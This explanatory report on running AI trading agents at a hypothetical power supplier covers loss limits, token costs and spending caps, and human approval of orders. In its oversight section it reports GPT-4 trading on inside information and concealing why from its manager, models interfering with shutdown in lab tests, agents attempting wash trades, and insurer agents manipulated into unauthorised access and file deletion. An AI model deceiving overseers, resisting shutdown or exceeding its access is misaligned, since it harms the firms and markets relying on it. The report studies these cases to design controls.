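The factor 2μ/σ² is the nonzero value of θ that keeps the average of exp(−θX) at 1, where X is the total profit so far. For normally distributed profits, this requires −θμ + θ²σ²/2 = 0, so θ = 2μ/σ². When a strategy reaches the limit, X = −L and exp(−θX) equals exp(θL). If it never reaches the limit, its profit eventually grows so large that exp(−θX) approaches zero. The average is therefore the chance of reaching the limit multiplied by exp(θL). Since this must equal 1, the chance of reaching the limit is exp(−θL).

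The last column of the table shows how long a broken strategy, which loses €1 million a year on average, takes to reach each limit.

| Loss limit | Chance that a working strategy ever reaches it | Average time for a broken strategy to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| €0.5 million | 36.8% | 6 months |
| €1 million | 13.5% | 1 year |
| €2 million | 1.8% | 2 years |
| €3 million | 0.2% | 3 years |

The times in the last column vary a lot. With a €1 million limit, half of all broken strategies would reach it within about eight months, but roughly one in nine would take more than two years.

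The best limit depends on how much the supplier trusts the strategy. Suppose a needless stop costs €2 million in lost profit while the supplier investigates and restarts, and a broken strategy loses the full limit of L million euros. If p is the probability that the strategy is broken and exp(−2L) is the probability that a sound strategy hits the limit, the expected cost in millions of euros is p × L + (1 − p) × 2 × exp(−2L).

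| Chance that the strategy is broken | Expected cost, €1 million limit | Expected cost, €2 million limit | Cheapest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €635,000 | €1,018,000 | €0.69 million |
| 20% | €417,000 | €429,000 | €1.39 million |
| 10% | €344,000 | €233,000 | €1.79 million |

A new strategy that the developer picked from 100 versions should have a tighter loss limit than one that has worked for several years.

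The firm may also need a lower limit than this calculation suggests if it has too little capital. If the supplier could not survive a €2 million loss, it could trade half as much. Halving every position halves both the average profit and the standard deviation, so a working strategy with a €1 million limit has the same 1.8% chance of being stopped needlessly. A broken strategy would still take two years to reach the limit, but would lose only half as much.

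The effect of a loss limit also depends on the point from which losses are measured. If the sideline earned €3 million before it broke, it would have to lose €4 million to fall €1 million below the start. The supplier could instead measure losses from the highest profit so far, but then even a working strategy would eventually reach any limit. On average, it would reach a €1 million limit after about 2.2 years and a €2 million limit after about 25 years. A strategy that broke when its profit was highest would reach the €2 million limit after about 18 months on average, so €2 million is the better choice for this kind of limit.

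### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the average profit never changes, but competitors copy successful strategies. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that the early advantage of hedge funds marketed as using AI can fade as the technology spreads. The supplier may also have overestimated the average, since backtests tend to overstate profits. If the sideline earned €500,000 a year with the same standard deviation, the chance of reaching the €1 million limit would be 36.8% instead of 13.5%. If the average were right but the standard deviation were €2 million, the chance would be 61%.

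It also assumes that profits change smoothly and follow a normal distribution, but power prices can jump. Suppose the sideline has lost €900,000 and still has to buy 1,000 MWh it has already sold when the price rises from €80 to €1,000 per MWh. It loses another €920,000 before anyone can act, bringing the total to €1.82 million despite the €1 million limit. The firm can use a loss limit to decide when to stop, but only a limit on positions can restrict how much it loses in a single jump.

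Finally, the formula covers a strategy's whole life, with no end date. A working strategy has a 9% chance of reaching the €1 million limit in its first year, which is two-thirds of its lifetime risk. A needless stop is therefore most likely early on, when the supplier knows least about whether the strategy works.

A yearly limit is too slow for sudden faults, so the supplier also needs a daily one. With 365 trading days a year, the standard deviation of the sideline's daily profit is about €52,000. If profits were normally distributed, a working strategy would lose more than €200,000 in a day only about once in 50 years. Price jumps would make such losses more common, but they would still be unusual enough to justify stopping trading and checking for faults. The daily limit would almost never catch a strategy that had slowly stopped working, because a loss of €1 million a year is only about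 €2,700 a day.

The PRA expects a bank's board to set tolerances for model errors and poor performance. The supplier's directors should likewise agree the loss limit before the sideline starts trading, because afterwards its developer can always blame losses on bad luck, sometimes correctly. To judge whether he is right, the reviewer should look at the price forecasts, since a year of trading produces thousands of them but only one annual profit figure. If the forecasts are still clearly more accurate than the challenger's, the loss probably came from bad luck or trading costs. Otherwise, the supplier should retire the strategy, even if it has not reached the limit.

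## What does the software cost to run, and how can spending be capped?

A strategy can stay within its loss limit and still earn less than it costs to run. Besides computing, the firm pays for data, trading, staff, compliance and mistakes. The software is worth running only if its gains cover all of these costs and leave more than a simpler method would. An AI agent's bill can also jump within minutes. In 2026, several large companies capped their staff's use of AI after costs rose sharply. Capping a trading agent's spending needs more care, because the cap can cut the agent off while the firm still holds a position.

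### Who sees which cost

Suppose the invented supplier is considering an AI agent to run its trading sideline. The simple alternative is a fixed rule that buys after a sharp price fall and sells after a sharp rise. The amounts below are invented and cover one year. Many vendors charge for language models in dollars, so the example assumes one dollar equals one euro.

| Item | Who usually sees it | AI agent | Fixed rule |
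|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and model fees | Technology department | €197,000 | €3,000 |
| Data | Whoever signed the subscription | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Exchange and broker fees | Finance department | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Spread and market impact | Often nobody | €240,000 | €80,000 |
| Staff who watch the software | Their own managers | €120,000 | €50,000 |
| Compliance and validation | Compliance and risk departments | €60,000 | €20,000 |
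| Average losses from errors | Senior managers, after an incident | €50,000 | €20,000 |
| **Total cost** | | **€757,000** | **€223,000** |
| **Gains before costs** | Trading desk | **€1,080,000** | **€600,000** |
| **Left for the supplier** | | **€323,000** | **€377,000** |

The agent is profitable, but the supplier would earn €54,000 more with the fixed rule, because the agent's extra gains of €480,000 do not cover its extra costs of €534,000.

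The extra costs would show up in the first year, but the extra gains would take much longer to confirm. If the gains averaged €480,000 a year with a standard deviation of €1 million, it would take about 17 years for the average to reach twice its standard error.

Spread and market impact are the largest cost in this example, although the firm receives no invoice for them. The spread is the gap between the best prices at which a firm can buy and sell. Market impact is the price change that the firm's own orders cause. The table assumes that together they cost €0.80 per MWh and that the agent trades three times as much as the rule. The supplier can measure both by comparing the price of each trade with the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices when the program decided to trade.

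Zhu and Cai also subtract the costs of delay and financing. They count saved staff time separately from trading returns, which makes sense because the supplier might save the same hours with an agent that only writes market summaries.

### What studies of trading agents count

Researchers often leave out some of these costs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies, of which 14 should have reported trading costs. Of those 14, seven reported nothing about them. The other seven reported something but fell short of the full standard, which required figures for commission and at least one other cost in every relevant experiment. Using a looser test, Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found explicit trading costs in 47 of 80 systems.

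Leaving out costs can change the result a great deal. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of one agent system on five stocks over a year. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to how much returns vary, was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Agents have done poorly against simple methods in several comparisons. In one test in *MemTrial* (2026), most language-model methods earned about as much before costs as a portfolio that held equal amounts of every asset. But they traded so often that it cost them 1.0 to 2.5 basis points a day (a basis point is 0.01%), against 0.1 for the equal portfolio. Over 252 trading days, that comes to 2.5% to 6.3% of the portfolio. *When Reasoning Fails* (2025) found that, on Indian stocks, ridge regression, a simple statistical method, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.2 after costs, against 1.5 for the best language model. A ratio above 4 is so high that the backtest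 probably overstated every method's performance, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

Some evidence is favourable. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a portfolio that just held its shares, which returned 0.4% over four months, and several returned more than 2%. But luck can produce a lead of that size. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Across 91 runs of six models, none earned a significant profit beyond what market movements and common investment styles explained.

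*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its simulated-money account returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. However, the account had a larger fall from its peak, and it ran on fixed-rule fallbacks instead of language models, so the result is better evidence for the rules than for paying model fees.

Paying for more computation did not reliably improve returns in *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026). The study had three language models rank 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024, and varied only how much each model reasoned before answering. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs, and in one repeated test, extra reasoning reduced returns by about 0.09% a day. The results were too uncertain to rule out a benefit, but a firm would be paying for one it could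 not yet detect.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* that evaluations rarely measure whether an agent's decisions earn back its model fees. In their tests, increasing capital or trading frequency only amplified or weakened the value of those decisions. A larger firm can spread the fees over more capital, but this does not make an agent that picks bad trades profitable.

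### What one agent costs in tokens

Vendors usually charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Suppose the supplier's agent reviews 12 power contracts, each for a different hour of delivery, every minute for ten hours. That makes 7,200 calls to the model a day. Each call sends 20,000 tokens of prices, news and instructions and returns 1,000 tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one call costs:

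20,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.06 + $0.015 = $0.075

The agent therefore costs $540 a day, or about $197,000 over 365 days, which is the first line of the table above.

Actual bills can be far lower. Chen and Wang paid $41.98 to run 8,088 tasks on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which used about 360 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. At that rate, roughly $0.11 per million tokens, the supplier's agent would cost about $17 a day. If it traded equally well on the cheaper model, its yearly profit would rise to about €514,000, well above the fixed rule's. Researchers who can wait for answers may pay less than a firm that needs them within seconds, so the supplier should use its own vendor's current prices.

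Settings affect the cost as much as prices do. In Chen and Wang's study, the model DeepSeek-Flash produced almost 18,000 output tokens per task on average, and 93% of them were reasoning, which adds to the bill. Caching reduces the bill because the vendor stores the part of a prompt that stays the same and charges less for reading it again.

| Version of the supplier's agent | Cost per call | Cost per day |
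|---|---|---|
| As described | $0.075 | $540 |
| 15,000 of the input tokens cached, at a tenth of the price | $0.0345 | $248 |
| Reasoning raises the output to 18,000 tokens | $0.33 | $2,376 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at Chen and Wang's average price | $0.0024 | $17 |

An engineer could more than quadruple the bill by switching on more reasoning, even if the software works correctly. The supplier should require approval for that change.

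### How companies overspent in 2026

Most documented cases involve employees using AI agents to write software, but a trading desk can run up the same kind of bill. Uber ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools and, according to reports cited by Fortune (2026), spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, could not connect the heavier use to more useful features for customers, saying "that link is not there yet".

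An Uber spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool (Willison, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*). An employee who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month. By August, Uber's chief technology officer said the cost per token had fallen, but he did not say whether Uber was using less computing overall. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, attributes the lower cost per token to better caching, a different default model, tests of new models for efficiency, and a display that shows engineers their costs per hour.

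Apple is imposing a hard cap of $200 a day on each engineer, according to a Bloomberg report of November 2026 cited in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. Walmart capped its in-house agent after use soared, according to its technology chief in Newsbomb's *«Φτιάξαμε ένα τέρας»*. Meta and AT&T also capped staff use, and Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked employees by usage, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report about a company that had set no usage limits. This is the most extreme figure and the hardest to check, because the company is unnamed.

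Falling token prices have not solved the cost problem. Rogelberg cites a Bain study in which the cost of tokens halved in a year while consumption grew by 450%, which would make the bill about 2.75 times as large.

Many firms still can't stop an AI agent's spending as it happens. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies. It found that 30% relied on caps or throttling built into their AI platforms, 25% had built their own gateway (a checkpoint that model calls pass through), and about 25% sent work to cheaper models. The remaining 21% only looked at logs afterwards. That share was only slightly lower, at 18%, among companies with at least 10,000 employees.

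### Alerts, throttling, a cheaper model and a hard cap

If a fault made the supplier's agent repeat its 12 calls every second instead of every minute, the agent would cost $54 a minute. If the fault began at the start of the day, spending would reach a daily cap of $1,000 in about 19 minutes. Without a cap, a fault that ran unnoticed for 14 hours overnight would cost about $45,000.

| Control | Setting at the supplier | Spent after one hour | Main weakness |
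|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3,240 | |
| Alert | Warns when spending exceeds $5 in a minute; someone stops the agent ten minutes later | $545 | Does nothing if nobody responds |
| Throttling | At most 24 calls a minute, twice the normal number | $108 | Genuine reviews may wait behind repeated ones |
| Cheaper model | A tenth of the price per token | $324 | May trade worse, and the fault continues |
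| Hard cap | No calls after $1,000 in a day | $1,000 | May leave a position unattended |

Throttling keeps spending lowest in the first hour, but the throttled agent would still spend $1,080 over a ten-hour day. Of these controls, only the hard cap limits total spending even if nobody notices the fault. The supplier should therefore use a throttle to slow spending, an alert to call someone, and a hard cap to limit the total if nobody responds.

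The period a cap covers matters too. An hourly cap of $100 would stop the faulty agent in under two minutes, while normal use of $54 an hour would stay under the cap. A monthly cap of $16,200, equal to 30 normal days, would let the fault run for five hours and then shut the agent down for the rest of the month. Monthly limits may suit employees, but a trading agent needs a daily limit and preferably an hourly one.

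Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends a token limit at the gateway and limits on steps and retries in the agent's own code. The article also puts each tool behind a circuit breaker, which can cut the tool off when something goes wrong. This would help with costs that a token limit misses. For example, if each call also bought market data for $0.02, the fault would add $14.40 a minute to the data bill. A cap is also weaker when usage is counted late. If the gateway received usage figures five minutes late, the agent would spend another $270 after reaching the cap.

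A cheaper model lowers the normal bill more than it protects against faults. Some evidence suggests firms should at least try one. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the quality of frontier models' decisions was statistically indistinguishable on 416 situations from live cryptocurrency trading, though their consistency differed sharply. But a model with cheap tokens may trade more. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents used options to hedge a holding of Nvidia shares, and trading fees over the same period ranged from $1,458 to $4,984, depending on the model. The supplier should therefore compare models on total cost, including trading fees.

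A cap on trading volume limits the cost of the spread and market impact, which the controls above do not. In the yearly table, the spread and market impact cost the supplier more than model fees. The agent trades about 820 MWh on an average day. At €0.90 per MWh for the spread, market impact and fees, a limit of 1,500 MWh a day would hold these costs to about €1,350 a day, provided large orders did not move the price more than usual.

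### Keeping money back to close positions

Like any other unplanned stop, a hard spending cap can leave a trading agent's position open, whereas a cap on a coding assistant just interrupts a programmer. If the agent still had to buy 100 MWh when it reached its $1,000 cap, a price rise of €20 per MWh would cost the supplier €2,000, about twice the cap.

The supplier can reserve part of the budget for closing positions. Reviewing all 12 contracts every minute for an hour costs $54, or $108 if every call needs one retry, so a reserve of $150 leaves some room. Once the agent has spent $850, the trading system would block orders that open or enlarge a position and allow only those that reduce one. A normal day costs $540, so the agent would rarely reach $850 without a reason.

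During a fault, though, the reserve would last less than three minutes at $54 a minute, so it is weak protection if it sits in the same account as the faulty agent. The supplier should set up a separate account and login for closing positions, and preferably use a simple program that makes no model calls. *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, an experiment with AI agents in trading tasks, supports this split. Agents became competitive with a conventional algorithm when they only judged which offers to accept, while ordinary code did the calculations and closed the positions.

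The closing program still needs a price feed and a connection to the exchange, so the cap must not cut those off. The trading agent should not share a budget with the supplier's programmers, because their coding tools could use up the money on a busy afternoon. Someone should get an alert when the agent's spending reaches $850, because the closing program may not find enough buyers or sellers to close every position.

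### Who should own the budget

At the supplier, the head of trading should own the agent's budget and answer for its results after all costs, including those billed to other departments. She knows what the agent is for and can change how it works. But she should not set the cap alone. If her traders earn a bonus of 10% of gains before costs, they get €108,000 from the agent and only €60,000 from the fixed rule, although the supplier as a whole earns more from the rule. If the bonus depended on profit after all costs, they would get €32,300 from the agent and €37,700 from the rule, so their interests would match the company's.

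The finance director should not set the cap alone either. She sees the model bill but not the open positions, and might choose a round $500 a day. On a normal day, the agent would then reach the cap after nine and a quarter hours, 45 minutes before it finished its work. It would be better for the head of trading to propose the cap, the finance director to approve it, and the risk officer to check that the reserve is enough to close the largest position the agent may hold. An engineer would then enforce the cap at the gateway, where the traders cannot change it.

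The supplier also needs a quick way to raise the cap when markets are unusually busy. At the advertising agency Brainlabs, according to Digiday, employees who reach a soft limit show their work to their department head. On a trading desk, the department head may share in the profits, so the request should go to the risk officer or someone in finance. The approver should first check whether the agent is making more decisions or only repeating the same ones, and the increase should expire at the end of the day.

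## Can people still oversee the software when it is an AI agent?

People can still oversee an AI agent that trades, but they cannot check everything it does. In recent tests, limits written in ordinary code blocked the orders they were designed to block, but people had to find some of the faults that no limit covered. Regulators and firms agree that a person must remain responsible for the agent. They disagree about how often that person should approve its actions, and about whether each firm's ability to stop its own agents will be enough once many agents trade in the same market.

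### How an agent differs from a conventional algorithm

A conventional algorithm usually gives the same answer to the same data, so the invented supplier can replay yesterday's prices and see what its program would do. A language model may answer differently each time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks and financial regulators, noted in its June 2026 draft guidance on AI that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change the output.

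If the supplier's agent made a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions, a test of 100 decisions would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The agent makes 7,200 decisions a day, so it would get about seven of them wrong. The supplier would need about 3,000 test decisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At $0.075 per call, the computing would cost only $225. Judging the answers would take far longer than generating them, because several different answers may be acceptable and a person may have to assess each one.

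An agent takes its goal from written instructions. If a supplier tells it to buy power as cheaply as possible, it may keep waiting for a lower price until trading closes, and the supplier then pays whatever the grid operator charges. A conventional program could make the same mistake, but an engineer could find the faulty rule in its code. According to CNA, the FSB's final guidance of October 2026 warns that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

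PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the guidance that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm should therefore review a new instruction or tool as carefully as new code. It should also repeat its tests regularly, because a vendor may change the underlying model without adequate notice.

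The text an agent reads can mislead it as well. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final guidance in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. False data can also mislead a conventional program, but an engineer can write a simple check that rejects a demand forecast of 5,000 MWh, and there is no equally simple check for misleading text.

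Pre-trade controls check only orders, but an agent may act in several systems. The controls would not detect it if the supplier's agent changed the demand forecast or emailed a customer the wrong quantity. The FSB draft notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs. The supplier's agent needs to read the demand forecast, for example, but not to change it. After a fault, staff would have to withdraw the agent's access to every system, because a kill switch only cancels orders.

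### How order checks affected two language models

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much order checks improve agents' conduct and how much they reduce trading. They built a simulated exchange and ran 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each with two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the current prices, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

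In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In others it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time, and could hold at most 30 lots. In half of the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

The researchers also varied the checks. One check rejected any order that was too large, that spread the agent's orders over too many prices, or that would trade with one of the agent's own waiting orders. A stricter version also capped the total size of the orders waiting on each side of the market. Afterwards, a surveillance program looked for signs of manipulation.

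Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. Haiku completed about 60% of the purchase and Sonnet nearly all of it. In market making, every alert came from an agent trading with itself. If the supplier's agent offered to sell 10 MWh at €81 and then bid €82 for the same hour, it could buy its own power. Such a trade gains the supplier nothing but makes the market look busier than it is, and regulators may treat it as manipulation.

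| Market-making sessions | Strict checks | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
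| Sonnet, with reminder | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The checks were bound to remove these alerts, because they rejected every order that would have traded with another of the agent's own orders. Sonnet still attempted such orders, and the checks rejected 16. A firm that counted only alerts would conclude that the agent had behaved perfectly, so it should count rejected orders too.

The strict checks also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices and only nine broke the cap on total size. A firm can use counts like these to see which rule blocks the most orders and decide whether to keep it.

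The reminder made Sonnet's alerts less frequent without detectably reducing its trading. It reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots per session, with no detectable benefit. Instructions are therefore worth testing on the model a firm uses, but even good ones cannot replace a limit. With the reminder, Sonnet still traded with itself in two of 30 sessions when nothing prevented it.

Better surveillance also brought false alarms. The researchers used search programs to generate manipulative trading that their fixed rules missed. A detector that learned from data caught all 2,400 of these test cases, but it wrongly flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. At a real firm, compliance staff would have to investigate each alarm.

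Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design manipulative strategies. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help detect them instead. The test used only one prompt on one model, and refusing an openly improper request is weak evidence of what a model does when improper conduct would help it reach a legitimate goal.

In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received inside information about a coming merger, traded on it although it knew that management disapproved, and usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the newer models in *TradeGauntlet* did nothing comparable. But those models received no inside information and did not have to explain their trades to a manager, so the results do not show that the problem has gone away.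 A reviewer should check an agent's trades against the firm's own records rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a firm should keep its means of stopping an agent outside the agent's control.

### One agent with and without human approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that ran on a broker's practice account, with live prices but no real money. Ordinary code watched the prices and sent orders when the conditions in a strategy file were met, for example "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Other code limited the value of each order and the number of trades per day. Every night, a language model reviewed the day and could propose changes to the rules. It could not place orders, give itself more authority or switch off the monitoring of a strategy.

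For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, these changes took effect as soon as they passed automatic checks, such as whether the strategy file had changed in the meantime.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
| Changes the nightly review proposed | 6 | 56 |
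| Changes the automatic checks rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the operator rejected beforehand | 2 | None possible |
| Time until a decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

Of the 56 changes, 24 came from a second account, a copy of the operator's real holdings that was added to the nightly review in mid-September.

The operator rejected two changes that had passed the automatic checks. Both would have meant buying shares close to the market price after a rise, and the operator preferred to wait, believing that the rally in semiconductor shares was temporary. Zhang does not report whether the operator was right, and people who override a price forecast often react to information already reflected in the price. The rejections show that a person can apply judgement that code cannot, which may or may not improve the results.

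On its first review, the agent also found a mistake that the operator had missed. One strategy was supposed to stop buying once a share made up 12% of the account. The rule compared the share's weight with 12, but the strategy measured weights as fractions, with 12% written as 0.12. No weight could reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The agent proposed a correction, which the operator approved.

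Once approval was no longer necessary, the agent added 19 rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Some of these rules may not have been bad, since the operator may have reorganised the strategy for other reasons, but the delay shows how long an unwanted rule can stay in force. If such a rule made the supplier buy 10 MWh too much every day and resell it at a loss of €10 per MWh, eight days would cost €800. The supplier could accept that loss, but a rule that could lose €100,000 in one evening would need approval before it took effect.

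Some of the most instructive faults passed every check. Four strategies sat in "draft" status for days, so their loss limits were not monitored, but every screen showed them as normal. In another case, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, so the software recorded the orders as sent and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. The operator discovered this by reading the trading journal. Zhang then made the software treat a reply without an order number as an error, and added a permanent "not monitored" label to strategies without monitoring. These faults resemble the missing data at Citigroup more than a failure of artificial intelligence, and a conventional program could have had them too.

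The evidence is limited because the operator is also the paper's first author, no money was at risk, and the market differed between the two periods. A safeguard that would have restored human approval after large losses was never triggered. Zhang therefore does not claim that either arrangement was safer, and does not report the account's return.

### What safeguards published agents have

Many agents have weaker safeguards than Zhang's. In their October 2026 audit, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena examined agents that trade options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and its seller can lose far more than the buyer paid for it.

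The researchers screened 765 software repositories and found 215 options-trading agents that anyone could download, as well as eight interfaces through which brokers let customers' agents trade. They then scored 26 systems: the eight broker interfaces, two academic systems and 16 open-source projects.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade without any mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach a loss with no upper limit | 13 of 26, including 6 of the 8 broker interfaces |
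| Enforce a limit on orders outside the language model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before trading | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Verify their text sources or cross-check market data | None of 26 |

These figures do not describe banks or large trading firms. Of the 215 projects, 198 date from 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming competition. The audit scored only public documents and code, so it could have missed private safeguards. Its results matter most for a small company that builds an agent from public code or connects one to a broker. Such a company should assume it has to add the limits itself.

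The audit also shows why human approval can fail even when the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, buys a protective option that lets it sell them at $95, and receives $100 overall. It can lose at most $400. If it leaves out the protective option and still receives $100, it can lose $9,900. Both trades bet that the share price will not fall, so a reviewer who sees only the direction of the bet could approve either one. The approval screen should therefore show the maximum loss, calculated by ordinary code.

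### Three positions on the person's role

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, it calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. Firms can adapt the guidance's 12 voluntary practices to their size and risks.

The FSB draft from June gives examples of such triggers, including a rule that one or two people must approve transactions above a certain value. The supplier could let its agent buy up to 30 MWh at a time and require approval for larger orders or for trading on a new exchange. The draft also advised firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this advice from the final version, which seems sensible, since a manager who expects an agent to make human mistakes will look for the wrong ones.

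The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), whose members include trade associations for banks in Europe, Asia and the United States, broadly supported the FSB's draft in July but urged the FSB to avoid wording that could require "human oversight" in all circumstances. It argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing can be more sustainable than manual reviews that add no value. The firm would still be accountable.

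GFMA's members have an interest in this argument because they would have to pay for the manual reviews. But the FSB draft supports part of it, acknowledging that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as the use of agents grows. The final guidance still scales oversight to risk, as GFMA wanted, but is firmer than the draft about agents in high-risk uses.

FMSB, the standards body for wholesale markets, relies more on limits than on approvals. In its February 2026 review, people supervise the trading system and can intervene, while price, size and loss limits outside the AI restrict it. FMSB expects practical limits to explaining how complex models reach their decisions, and wants firms to concentrate on monitoring the results. Controls that are independent of an AI system matter more as its autonomy increases. FMSB also wants one person to be accountable for each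 agent's code and another for its use in the business.

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that regulators had not designed existing frameworks for autonomous agents. She thought that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Separately, she raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested exploring these in simulations and did not propose a rule.

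These positions have more in common than their different emphases suggest. The FSB does not ask people to approve every action, and Breeden and FMSB would both keep some human supervision. In practice, they differ over how quickly people can respond, whether people stay alert, and what happens when many firms' agents make the same mistake.

FMSB and the FSB draft also differ on using AI to oversee the agent. The FSB draft accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while FMSB warns that putting AI into the control layer could create new risks for the whole market. A firm can respect both views by letting an AI system raise alerts while ordinary code enforces the limits, so that the limits still hold if the AI misses something.

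### Can a person keep up?

If a trader spent 30 seconds on each of the supplier agent's 7,200 daily decisions, the reviews would take 60 hours a day. At €40 an hour, they would cost €2,400, more than four times the agent's computing bill. But most decisions lead to no order. If the agent trades 820 MWh a day in orders of 10 MWh, it sends 82 orders, and reviewing only those would take 41 minutes.

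The time reviewers spend on orders is therefore less of a problem than the time orders spend waiting for review. Someone has to be available for the whole trading day, and prices move while each order waits. If the delay makes the average price worse by €0.50 per MWh, it costs the supplier €410 a day, or about €150,000 a year. That is nearly half of the €323,000 that the hypothetical agent earns after all other costs.

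Zhang's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposed change, and once took more than three days, over a weekend. Delays this long are acceptable for a change to a strategy but not for an order that is only worth sending in the next minute.

Firms can reduce the conflict by asking people to approve rules instead of individual actions. The FSB draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. Staff approve each rule before the bank applies it to millions of payments a day. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB reports that the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year.

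At the supplier, the trader could approve a plan in the morning, such as buying 60 MWh between two and five o'clock for no more than €82 per MWh. The agent would choose when to buy, and ordinary code would reject anything outside the plan. The trader would make one decision instead of six, and no order within the plan would wait for her. If the price jumps to €95, the agent can't buy within the limit and has to ask her. A delay is then more expensive, but the supplier also has good reason to want a person's judgement.

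### Do reviewers stay alert?

Human approval provides little oversight if the reviewer approves everything. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Its draft suggests investigating reviewers who always accept an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping, and patterns of overrides that may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goals.

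A high approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. Zhang's operator approved 11 of the 12 orders that needed a decision, and 53 of the 57 strategy changes that came through a chat with the agent during the second period. The proposals may have been good, and the operator may have asked for many of the changes, but an inattentive reviewer would produce similar numbers.

The supplier could test whether the trader catches bad orders by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty one to her queue, which the system would block from reaching the exchange. If she caught 20 out of 20, the supplier could be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 14% of such orders. If she caught only 10, the supplier should not count on her approval. It should tell its traders about these tests and use the results to improve the screen and the workload rather than to punish them, because a trader who feared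 punishment might reject good orders as well.

People also notice more when they see fewer requests. If the agent sends 82 orders a day and one a month is faulty, a trader who reviews every order would look at about 2,500 to find it. If only three orders a day were large enough to need approval, she would look at about 90 a month. She would never see a faulty small order, so the automatic limits would have to keep the damage from small orders low. GFMA's case against blanket review is strong on this point, because unnecessary requests take attention away from important ones.

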